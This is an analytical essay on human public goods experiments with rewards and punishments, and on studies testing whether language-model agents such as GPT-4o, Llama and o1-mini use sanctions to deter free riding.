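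The rewards worked much like a threat, because players who contributed little risked losing them. Any given group member was more likely than not to reward a player who contributed more than 15 tokens, but unlikely to reward one who contributed ten or fewer. Free riding gained a player 12 tokens, as in Fehr and Gächter's game, so losing one reward cancelled the gain and losing two outweighed it. Rand and colleagues describe withholding a reward as a form of punishment, and suggest that people may mostly punish each other this way because it damages relationships less.

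Some of the rewarding had little to do with the public good, however. In one group that could only reward, cooperation collapsed and everyone free rode, but three of the six pairs of players kept up a profitable exchange of rewards. A high rate of rewards therefore isn't evidence of norm enforcement unless the rewards depend on contributions.

### Who prefers punishment

People often choose rewards over punishments, even where punishment works better. In *Choosing the carrot or the stick* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008), groups voted on whether to add rewards or punishments to a public goods game. They typically voted for rewards, although punishment was better at sustaining high cooperation. Groups also cooperated more under a rule they had chosen than under the same rule imposed from outside.

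Experience can change this preference. Gürerk also ran an experiment in which team leaders chose between rewarding and punishing their teammates. Almost all leaders started with rewards, and teams with rewards did better at first. But teams with punishment later overtook them, most leaders eventually switched to punishment, and cooperation under rewards broke down completely. In another of his experiments, people who had seen the results of earlier groups were less reluctant to join a community with punishment. Many people seem not to foresee how well punishment will work and to learn it from results. This matches the prediction that someone who sanctions to deter should change course when a sanction fails.

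In *Institutional Preferences, Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2019) ran a public goods game with 312 male farmers from 26 villages in northwestern China. The men played in groups of three, with 10 yuan each. After five rounds, they said which of two automatic rules they would prefer: a fine of one yuan for the lowest contributor in the group, or a bonus of one yuan for the highest. They then played five more rounds under a rule that the researchers assigned at random.

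Of the 312 men, 232 preferred the bonus. This is weak evidence of whether they understood deterrence, because the fine was too small to deter anyone from free riding. Each yuan in the pot returned half a yuan to its contributor, so a man who kept all 10 yuan gained five and lost at most one to the fine. The men's choice also had no effect on which rule they got. Yang and colleagues made both incentives weak on purpose, to resemble rules that local authorities can't properly enforce, and neither rule changed contributions significantly.

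The 80 men who preferred punishment contributed less than the others both before the rules took effect (5.05 yuan against 6.26) and afterwards (4.69 against 6.34). They already contributed less in the first round, so selfish partners alone don't explain the difference. In separate choices about dividing money, men who would lower another person's payoff to avoid falling behind were about twice as likely to prefer the fine as men who chose generously. So a preference for punishment can go with free riding and envy, and an agent that chooses punishment over rewards isn't necessarily trying to protect cooperation.

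### Punishing the people who contribute

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game that 1,120 students in 16 cities played for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Students stayed in the same groups of four, and each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. In every city, some students punished players who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. The table shows average contributions in the three cities with the least antisocial punishment, followed by the three with the most.

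| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Low contributors in those cities also responded less when others punished them, as we would expect from Schelling's point about threats and promises.

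Revenge probably explains much of this behaviour. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. Across the whole sample, they punished antisocially more after receiving more punishment. Students from countries with a weaker rule of law, and with greater public tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, also punished antisocially more. Some of the punishment classed as antisocial may have been less malicious than the term suggests. A player who contributed five tokens and punished someone who contributed eight, for example, might have wanted everyone to contribute more. In most cities, people punished antisocially less when the target had contributed more, which is consistent with that motive.

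Ten rounds may be too few to judge how punishment affects a group's earnings, because most of the losses come early. The economists Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment, published by Gächter and colleagues in 2008, in which groups stayed together for 50 rounds and the option to punish raised both cooperation and earnings. In a longer game, later gains can make up for the initial losses, but only if punishment increases contributions. Rand and colleagues point out that this almost certainly wouldn't happen where antisocial punishment is common.

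### Do people punish in order to deter?

Punishment can deter free riders even if nobody intends it to. To find out what people intend, researchers have to remove the benefits of deterrence and see how much people still punish.

One way to test whether people punish for their own later benefit is to make sure that they never meet their targets again. Fehr and Gächter ran two additional sessions of 24 people in which no two players met more than once. People punished low contributors about as heavily as in the ordinary reshuffled groups. They punished even in the last round, when punishment could no longer improve a free rider's behaviour towards other players. In earlier rounds, that could have been a public-spirited player's motive.

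A wish to deter may still have been one motive for punishing. Punishment rose more steeply with a player's shortfall in fixed groups, where punishers would benefit from any improvement. For each token that a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the player received an extra 0.42 punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 in reshuffled ones. Another explanation is that fixed groups had settled on a shared standard, so breaking it caused more offence.

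Anger seems to play a part. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed only two tokens. Their median anger was six on a seven-point scale if the rest of the group had contributed around 16, but four if the rest had contributed around five. A free rider does nearly the same harm by withholding tokens in both cases, since each token adds the same amount to the pot whatever others give. A punisher interested only in deterrence would therefore have similar reasons to act in both cases, whereas an angry one would punish more when the others had contributed more.

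Hiding the punishment is a cleaner test of whether people punish to deter. In the trust game run by Crockett and colleagues, men spent less on punishment when the target would never discover it, but they still punished. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports that people in a contribution game also paid to punish when nobody would observe it until the session was over, too late to influence anyone's play. The researchers take this as support for the view that people enjoy punishing.

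The other players kept cooperating in that experiment, perhaps because they correctly expected people to punish shirkers. Fear of punishment supported contributions as much as visible punishment did. A taste for retribution can therefore make threats credible, as game theory suggests it should. This also means that effective deterrence in a group isn't evidence that the individual punishers were thinking about deterrence.

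Becker's condition gives certainty and severity equal weight, but criminologists studying real crime have generally found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. Public goods experiments don't test this well because everyone sees every contribution, so a free rider is uncertain only about whether others will pay to punish. Still, the finding suggests that a punisher who wants to deter would respond moderately to every serious offence rather than very severely to a few.

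Human behavior is therefore only partly useful as a standard for judging whether an AI agent understands deterrence. The human ratio of 1.66 punishments to rewards comes from a game in which rewards achieved little, and it includes punishment by newcomers who may only have been following the local custom. An agent could match that ratio by imitating human anger or conformity. A more useful benchmark is how people adjust their sanctions to circumstances, such as when they spend less on punishment that is secret or when leaders switch to punishment after rewards have failed.

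## The public goods experiment in which language models chose rewards

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models choose between a group with sanctions and a group without, as people had done in Gürerk's experiment. The published numbers support the researchers' doubt about deterrence much better for some models than for others.

### How the game worked

Seven copies of one model played together for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. Agents in the group with sanctions then saw what the other members had contributed and could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing them. As in the earlier seven-player example, each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Agents in the group without sanctions kept the extra 20. Each agent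 earned 52 tokens a round if all seven contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

Agents couldn't send messages, and their labels changed every round. But the prompts listed the contributions, earnings, and sanctions given and received of every agent in both groups over the last five rounds, so an agent could learn from another agent's punishment. Because all sanctions were visible, we can't compare open sanctions with hidden ones. The prompts printed in the paper's appendix give the number of the current round but not the total, so the agents couldn't tell that round 15 was the last. We therefore can't use this experiment to check whether agents sanction less when there are no later rounds to influence.

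The prompts didn't tell agents what to aim for, but they showed each agent its total earnings and rank. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the prompts also described the payoffs and called the situation a "public goods game", which a model is likely to recognise from its training data. They argue that games like this one can show that models sustain norms, but not what the models would care about if nobody had given them payoffs. Some agents supplied a goal themselves, including one that wrote "the goal is to maximize payoffs". This makes it harder to judge whether the agents understood deterrence, because an agent that isn't trying to raise contributions has no reason to deter free riding, even if it understands how to.

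The researchers ran the games between 1 January and 10 March 2025. They tested four traditional models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the last at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each model played five games, except o1-preview and o3-mini-high, which played only one each because of the expense. (A single game with o1-preview cost $55, compared with 19 cents for GPT-4o-mini.)

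### What the models did

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punish-to-reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini-high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
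| o3-mini-medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini-low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The figures for people and models measure slightly different things. In Gürerk's data, 18.3 tokens is the average contribution of people who were in the sanctioning group at the time, while those outside it contributed 2.9. The 92.9% is the share of people who chose sanctions in the last round only. The figures for models cover every agent in every round. This difference matters little for Llama, whose agents almost never left the sanctioning group, but it makes the other models look worse than they should compared with people.

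Every model had a lower ratio than people did, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wrote that this "raises doubts about whether LLMs understand deterrence". The gap is less certain for o3-mini-high. Its ratio of 0.88 comes from one group of seven agents and is only about 1.3 standard errors below the human ratio, which has a standard error of 0.60.

The paper's main finding is that reasoning models cooperated less than traditional ones. But at higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens) and had a higher ratio of punishments to rewards (0.22, 0.71 and 0.88). This is weak evidence, since it covers only three settings, one of them with a single game. Still, it compares settings of the same model, and it doesn't support the idea that reasoning itself makes agents contribute less.

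### Four patterns over time

The researchers sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the game. All four traditional models became more cooperative. These models generally moved towards the group with sanctions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Its agents spent 41% of their rounds in the group without sanctions, yet none of them ever contributed five tokens or fewer. People in the group without sanctions ended up contributing nothing, so GPT-4o-mini's agents apparently had some reason to contribute other than the threat of punishment or the hope of reward.

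That observation comes close to a test that Anagnou and Salge propose of whether a group maintains a norm socially. The test removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The experiment only approximates this, because agents chose their own group and could return to the other one in the next round.

The o1-mini agents, by contrast, gradually left the group with sanctions, and their contributions fell to zero. One agent's justifications show how this happened. In round 1 it joined the group with sanctions, hoping to encourage contributions, and contributed 10 tokens. It later wrote that punishments had left it with about −10.71 tokens for that round. From round 2 on, it free rode in the group without sanctions.

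The agent must have received at least eight punishment tokens to finish that low, even if it had spent all 20 of its own sanctioning tokens. Withholding 10 tokens in a group of seven gains an agent 7.7, so three punishment tokens would have been enough to deter it. The other agents punished a middling contribution at least twice as heavily as deterrence required, and the target left. Punishers in this game have to allow for that, because a member who expects to do better outside the group can leave and escape all later sanctions.

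At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini hardly changed its contributions. In one o3-mini-medium game, all seven agents contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round, earned 46 each instead of the possible 52, and sanctioned no one because nobody departed from the norm.

The researchers called o1-preview and o3-mini-high unstable because their agents alternated between cooperating and defecting. Each model played only one game, so we can't tell whether another would have gone the same way. An o1-preview agent also found a loophole. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes, so it can earn 52 tokens without cooperating. People in the original experiment couldn't do this because a lone member made no contribution decision.

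### The reasons the agents gave

The researchers had GPT-4o, one of the models they were testing, sort the agents' justifications into 15 kinds of reason, and a text could fall under several. They highlighted these differences between the four cooperative models and o1-mini:

| Reason | Decision | Cooperative models | o1-mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fostering cooperation | Contribution | 91.5% | 28.1% | +63.4 |
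| Gaining control of the game or of others' behaviour | Choice of group | 68.5% | 30.1% | +38.4 |
| Self-interest or Nash equilibrium | Contribution | 3.6% | 35.9% | −32.3 |
| Free riding on others | Contribution | 0.1% | 28.3% | −28.2 |
| Keeping things simple | Choice of group | 0.4% | 27.3% | −26.9 |

The cooperative models also mentioned fostering cooperation 51.5 points more often than the unstable models when they decided what to contribute.

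The models' justifications for their sanctions are the most relevant to deterrence. The cooperative models cited cooperation in 85% of cases, moral considerations in 35%, and control and a wish to avoid retaliation in 31% each. Moral reasons had appeared in only 1% of their justifications for contributions. The moral reasons for sanctions would fit a rule of fairness, while the worry about retaliation suggests that some agents avoided punishing to protect themselves rather than to spare the target. That worry was mostly misplaced, because a punished agent couldn't identify its punisher once the labels had changed. For the other models, the published table mostly repeats one figure across three of the four patterns, so it can't support a comparison.

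None of the 15 categories is about discouraging free riding. A justification such as "I punished agent 3 so that it contributes more" could count as control, as cooperation or as both, and so could a justification for a reward. The classification therefore can't show how often agents sanctioned to deter.

The researchers contrast two agents' justifications. A Llama agent contributed all 20 tokens in round 6 to raise the project's earnings, adding that this "might influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments". An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". Their attitudes differ, but both agents treat sanctions as something that changes what other agents do. The o1-mini agent wrote that others were unlikely to contribute more because there was no "threat or incentive of sanctions".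 Llama was more explicit in round 1, writing that "the threat of sanctions can deter free-riding".

The models can state the idea of deterrence when it comes up, but what they say is not reliable evidence of whether they act on it. For example, one o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

### Checks with other settings

The researchers changed one setting at a time for Llama and o1-mini to see whether the results depended on the numbers chosen, and ran one game for each change.

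| Setting | Llama: average contribution | o1-mini: average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 18.7 of 20 | 5.4 of 20 |
| Pot multiplied by 1.2 | 18.7 of 20 | 4.0 of 20 |
| Pot multiplied by 2.5 | 18.8 of 20 | 1.4 of 20 |
| Punishment token removes one token | 18.8 of 20 | 6.1 of 20 |
| Punishment costs three tokens and removes three | 18.5 of 20 | 3.3 of 20 |
| Endowment of 10 | 9.5 of 10 | 5.0 of 10 |
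| Endowment of 40 | 34.3 of 40 | 6.1 of 40 |

Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept free riding, so the broad contrast between them doesn't depend on one set of payoffs. It is a little suspicious, though, that Llama's contributions hardly moved when the multiplier changed the cost of contributing, or when punishment lost two thirds of its force. Agents that contributed because they feared punishment might have reacted when it weakened. o1-mini contributed least when the multiplier was highest, even though free riding gains least in that setting. This may well be noise, since there was only one game per setting.

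The published results for the changed settings cover only contributions, choice of group and free riding, and leave out how much the agents rewarded or punished. With those figures, the games could have been a good test of deterrence, because an agent that sanctions to deter should punish less when punishment costs more or achieves less.

The researchers also rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project. Llama behaved as before, while o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. In the story, the sanctioning group was "The Accountable Group" and punishment tokens were for those "who don't invest sufficiently". The original prompts had avoided such hints about who deserves what, so o1-mini may have been responding to the hints rather than the new setting.

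### How much the models punished

A punish-to-reward ratio doesn't tell us how much punishment there was. We can estimate that from the payoffs. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, and each punishment token subtracts four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Rewards cancel out, because one agent gains what another gives. If $\bar{c}$ is the average contribution and $p$ the average number of punishment tokens each agent spends per round, then

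$$\text{average payoff} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4p$$

For Llama, the formula predicts earnings of 51.2 tokens without punishment. Its agents earned 46.8, so they must have spent about 1.1 punishment tokens each per round. With a punishment-to-reward ratio of 0.06, that implies about 18 reward tokens each. GPT-4o provides a check on the method because its ratio rounds to zero. The formula predicts 48.2 tokens without punishment, and its agents earned 48.1.

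The same calculation for each model, counting only agents in the sanctioning group, gives these estimates:

| | Punishment tokens per agent per round | Reward tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 | 15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.1 | 18 |
| o1-preview | 1.1 | 13 |
| o3-mini-low | 1.1 | 5 |
| o3-mini-medium | 1.3 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 6 |
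| o3-mini-high | 3.8 | 4 |

These estimates are rough because they start from rounded averages and because o3-mini-medium's published payoff per round doesn't quite match its published total. Even so, they considerably change the interpretation of the results. In the first round of the human experiment, when people punished heavily, the same formula gives about 2.4 punishment tokens per member. Three of the models averaged more than that over the whole game.

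Gürerk reports that people also rewarded and punished less as the game went on, while the ratio between rewards and punishments stayed fairly stable, and that the threat of punishment could then support cooperation by itself. By the last round, the formula gives less than a tenth of a punishment token per person. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much a group punishes.

The ratio also measures the number of tokens spent rather than their effect. Since a punishment token has three times the effect of a reward token, any group with a ratio above one third takes more from its members through punishment than it gives them through rewards. That was true of GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini-medium and o3-mini-high. Describing these four as merely optimising for positive interactions would be odd, though the description fits Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-preview much better.

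### Who there was to punish

In five of the nine rows for models, every agent always contributed more than five tokens. Those groups had no free riders to punish, so they would tend to have a low ratio whether or not their agents understood deterrence.

Other models had many free riders, but most could not be punished, because agents could sanction only members of their own group. o1-mini's agents, for example, spent 72% of their rounds in the group without sanctions. In the o1-preview game, agents made 105 decisions about contributions (seven agents, 15 rounds). They made 55 of these in the group without sanctions, and 54 of the 105 were free riding. The justifications describe agents in that group repeatedly contributing nothing, so nearly all of the free riding probably happened there. If so, o1-preview's ratio of 0.08 is almost no evidence of how its agents treat free riders, because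 they hardly ever had the chance to punish one.

In the o3-mini-high game both numbers are 31, which may be a coincidence. But if every free rider was in the group without sanctions, then the punishments in the other group, about 280 tokens by my formula, fell mostly on agents who had contributed 15 tokens or more.

The same question arises for GPT-4o-mini, without any need to guess about groups. Its agents included no free riders, and 83% of their contributions were 15 tokens or higher. If all of their punishment had gone to the remaining 17%, each of those moderate contributions would have received about 11 punishment tokens, when three or four would have deterred it. So the agents either punished moderate contributors far too heavily or punished high contributors as well. Either would be poor deterrence, but it wouldn't seem to show a reluctance to harm.

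### Whether the rewards were contingent

Divided evenly, Llama's 18 reward tokens per agent would come to three for each of the other six members. That is enough to deter complete free riding, if Llama's agents would have withheld the tokens from a free rider. DeepSeek-V3's rewards were slightly too small to deter complete free riding but large enough to deter partial free riding.

It is unknown whether the agents would have withheld rewards from agents who contributed less. The paper and its appendices don't count who received rewards and punishments, and the agents' justifications support different answers. One Llama agent chose to "reward all agents equally", but everyone had contributed the maximum, so a rule of rewarding only full contributors would have led to the same choice. Another wrote that it should reward full contributors and potentially punish the others, "if there were any",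 which is a contingent plan but was never tested.

In round 15, a Llama agent suggested giving priority to agents who had received fewer rewards in earlier rounds. This would make rewards depend on past luck rather than contributions. It was also impossible, because the labels had changed and the agent couldn't tell who had received fewer rewards. The justification reads more like general advice on keeping a team happy than a plan for this game.

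Agents have a good reason to prefer rewards, because punishments destroy wealth while rewards only transfer it. An agent that cares about the group's earnings should therefore punish only if it expects punishment to increase later contributions.

But that argument doesn't explain why an agent would give 18 tokens a round to members who already contribute everything. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a reward adds to the group's wealth only if its effect exceeds its cost, and here they are equal. Some agents seem to have missed this. An o1-preview agent wrote that agents who rewarded one another had earned more, and cited a round in which it made 66 tokens. It made that much because it received 19 reward tokens and gave away fewer, so other agents paid for its gain. The researchers' phrase about positive interactions seems about right for agents that give rewards because they think mutual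 rewards create wealth.

### Contributions that nobody punished

The best evidence for the researchers' doubt comes from GPT-4o. Its agents contributed between 6 and 14 tokens in 47% of cases, and almost nobody punished them for it. If they had all contributed 20 tokens instead of the average of 13.7, each would have earned nearly four tokens more per round. Punishment would also have been cheap, since spending three tokens on it would have outweighed the gain from withholding ten. We could say there was nobody to punish only if we counted no contribution above five tokens as an offence, and people in experiments punish smaller shortfalls than that.

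GPT-4o's agents may have had reason to wait, since contributions were rising anyway. They may also have given smaller rewards to low contributors, but the published results don't show whether they did. Neither possibility explains why they almost never tried even one punishment token in 525 decisions about contributions. Aversion to harm would explain it, as would a failure to see that punishment might later earn back the tokens spent on it.

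The o3-mini-medium group that stayed at 10 tokens is a more ambiguous case. One of its agents wrote in round 1 that sanctions would let it "penalize free riders or reward those who contribute adequately", and it stayed in the sanctioning group throughout to keep that option. It seems to have understood sanctions as a way to defend the existing norm, which gave it no reason to use them because nobody deviated. But it never used them to move the group towards a better norm, so each of the seven agents earned six fewer tokens a round than it could have.

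Such outcomes are more likely when the agents are identical. In the replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues, an average of only 16% to 30% of high contributors punished, depending on the laboratory, and that minority was enough to sustain cooperation in most places. A human group can rely on a few members who are readier to punish than the rest. If one copy of GPT-4o won't punish, the other six probably won't either. Comparing people with models therefore partly means comparing mixed groups with uniform ones.

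A low ratio seems to be weak evidence that a model fails to understand deterrence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could learn much more from their existing records by reporting how many tokens of each kind agents gave at each level of contribution. For Llama, they would also need to run a new game with at least one agent instructed to free ride, because Llama's groups never contained anyone to deter.

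### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a replication that lets newer models choose between rewarding and punishing. The models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* are newer, but they could only punish. One advantage of removing rewards is that an agent can no longer try to influence a free rider by rewarding everybody else.

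## Experiments in which agents can punish but not reward

When punishment is the only sanction, an agent must either punish a free rider or tolerate the free riding. Researchers have run several public goods games of this kind with language models. Most of the models punished, but this seldom increased cooperation.

### Frequent punishment and falling contributions

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Raad Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same payoffs as the earlier four-player example. In one version, agents could also punish each other after each round, and each token they spent removed three from the punished agent.

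For the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of games. A game counts even if it has only one purchase, so the amount agents spent is more informative. The median was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. People in Gürerk's experiment spent about as much in their first round but almost nothing by the last. Including the targets' losses, this spending costs a group 10 tokens per member each round, while full cooperation gains each member only 12.

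Punishment usually raises people's contributions, but here final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Across eleven models, those that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls (rank correlation −0.84). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, but that groups respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Part of the difference comes from how much the groups contributed without punishment. Human contributions usually decay without it, so punishment has a lot of room to raise them. Only one of the eleven models showed that decay, and four were still contributing at least 97% of their endowments in the last round. Punishment could hardly have raised those four models' contributions, and agents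 who wanted to deter free riding would have found almost nobody to punish. The article doesn't break punishment down by target, so we can't check whether the agents punished only the few low contributors or everyone.

### Which way the causation runs

The correlation might mean that punishment drove contributions down. Contributions might also have fallen for some other reason, giving agents more to punish. Or some models might behave more erratically than others, which would produce both uneven contributions and more punishment.

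The two models that never punished illustrate the problem. In the games without punishment, Qwen3-8B contributed everything and Qwen3-14B contributed half in the first and last rounds, with no variation across 30 games. If every agent does the same thing, none stands out as a target. This constancy could explain both why the models never punished and why their contributions stayed steady. The two models probably also strengthen the correlation, since they sit at one end of it.

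Comparing the same model with and without the punishment option is sounder, because the experimenter decided which groups had the option. But adding it also lengthens the instructions, and these models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Some of the fall in contributions could therefore be a reaction to the added text.

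A better test would change how much the agents punish. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They ran four models through a version of Fehr and Gächter's game in 268 combinations of model and wording, then repeated each game with one sentence added to every agent's instructions.

| Added instruction | Acts of punishment per game | Decisions to contribute something | Average contribution (out of 20) |
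|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 84.8% | – |
| Be willing to spend to make a point | +15.6 | −2.7 points | +1.45 |
| Contribute what you expect others to | −3.6 | +12.0 points | +0.98 |
| Take the option that leaves you the most | −4.9 | −78.6 points | −7.61 |

The first added sentence more than tripled punishment without causing a fall in cooperation like those in Bin Tareaf's games, which makes it less likely that punishment itself destroys cooperation. The second raised contributions and cut punishment by about half, as we would expect if low contributions provoke punishment. Neither result is decisive, because each sentence may also have changed contributions directly. For example, an agent willing to "spend to make a point" might do so by contributing.

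Without any added sentence, the agents punished in a way that could hardly deter anyone. They aimed 52% of their punishment at agents who had contributed at least the group's average. Agents who had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than those who hadn't. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, by contrast, low contributors usually gave more after being punished. Schelling's point about threats and promises would explain the difference.

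### Whom the agents punished

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Po Han Teo compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The game again had four players, ten rounds and the same payoffs. The last column below shows the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. Punishment can deter free riding only if this number is negative.

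| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions at every size. At three sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the 32-billion model clearly did the reverse. If the figures count punishment points, each of which removes three tokens, a full free rider in that model's groups would lose 15 more tokens to punishment than a full contributor would. Free riding gains 12 tokens, so the punishment would just meet the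 deterrence condition. However, an agent following a fairness rule would punish the same targets, and Teo treats the targeting results as tentative because they changed with both model size and wording.

Antisocial punishment among people is probably often revenge, so Teo checked whether agents that were punished in one round punished more in the next. They didn't at any model size. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models were already punishing high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

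The prompts in the appendix, which Teo describes as exact reproductions, make these results harder to interpret. The prompt for punishing gives the agent the current round's contributions and the price of a punishment point. It leaves out earlier rounds, any punishment the agent has received, and the fact that the game will continue. Without knowing it had been punished, an agent could hardly punish in revenge. Even an agent that understood deterrence had little reason to punish, because it wasn't told there would be later rounds in which behavior could improve.

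The printed prompts for contributing don't mention punishment either. If the punishment games used the same text, agents could notice punishment only as an unexplained drop in their earnings. We would then learn little from these games about how the models respond to a threat they know about.

Another problem was that the software that read the agents' decisions recorded no punishment when it couldn't find a number in a reply, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher. Teo expects little effect on the targeting figures, although false zeros would tend to pull them towards zero.

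Teo's test of four names for the same sanction also gave inconsistent results. In the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" to 10.7 when it was called "punishment". In the 7-billion-parameter model, "fee" produced the highest contributions and "punishment" the lowest. Because harsher words had no consistent effect, Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's economic cost. But the cost was the same under all four names, and the gap between names in the larger model is more than twice the effect of adding punishment. Random variation or sensitivity to wording seems at least as likely an explanation.

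### The end of the game

Teo also tested whether knowing when the game will end affects contributions when agents can't punish. Teo told some agents that there would be ten rounds, and others that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version. Smaller models and models without post-training showed no such difference.

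More cooperation is the right response in theory, since with these payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. But when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature (a setting for how random a model's choices are) except one. Teo treats the exception as noise.

Teo concludes that the model retrieves a cooperative pattern associated with open-ended games and doesn't work out what its position in the game implies. This is plausible, but the experiment used only one continuation probability. Comparing 80% with 20% would test it better, because a model that only recognises an open-ended game should cooperate equally in both, while one that works out the incentives should cooperate less at 20%. Contributing in the last round isn't necessarily a mistake, because the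 neutral prompt set no goal and an agent that cares about the group's earnings has a reason to contribute to the end. The 32-billion-parameter model also contributed more when the prompt listed higher contributions by the other players, to about the same degree as people who cooperate conditionally.

These tests concern contributions rather than sanctions, but Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how expecting fewer future interactions affects punishment. When they told agents "You will not meet these people again", the number of acts of punishment stayed almost the same, at 7.5 a game compared with 6.7 without the message. An agent that punishes to change later behaviour should have punished less.

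That evidence is weaker than it looks. The same four agents still played together for up to ten rounds, so the sentence could refer to the time after the game. After agents read it, the frequency of zero contributions also rose by about three quarters, while punishment rose by only an eighth, so they may have punished less per offence.

### Agents that try to maximise their own score

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) told agents that their sole objective was to maximise their own score. Each group consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents knew that the game had ten rounds, and their prompts listed all earlier contributions and punishments, so they had the information they needed to use punishment as a deterrent.

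Four agents who never contributed or punished would earn 200 tokens each over the game, and four who always contributed would earn 320. The agents earned 211.7 on average, so they captured very little of the possible gain.

Other groups first played simpler games, and another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote short strategic lessons from the results for the agents' prompts. After the full sequence, agents earned 153.6 tokens. Since a group can average less than 200 only by punishing, these agents must have lost at least 46 tokens each, on average, to punishment, yet their contributions fell faster than those of untrained groups. Some lessons from three-round games recommended defecting from the start, and the agents followed this advice in a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. When Madmoun and Lahlou substituted bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", earnings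 rose to 251.1, so it was evidently the lessons that had lowered earnings, not the experience of playing the earlier games.

In another test, agents could broadcast one word before contributing. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. These figures imply that spending on punishment roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.9 tokens per agent per round. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

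Losing money this way wouldn't distinguish the agents from people. Alsobay (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, reports on 7,100 participants under 360 sets of conditions. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The failure of punishment to raise contributions in the experiments by Bin Tareaf, Teo and Liu and colleagues does look unlike human behaviour.

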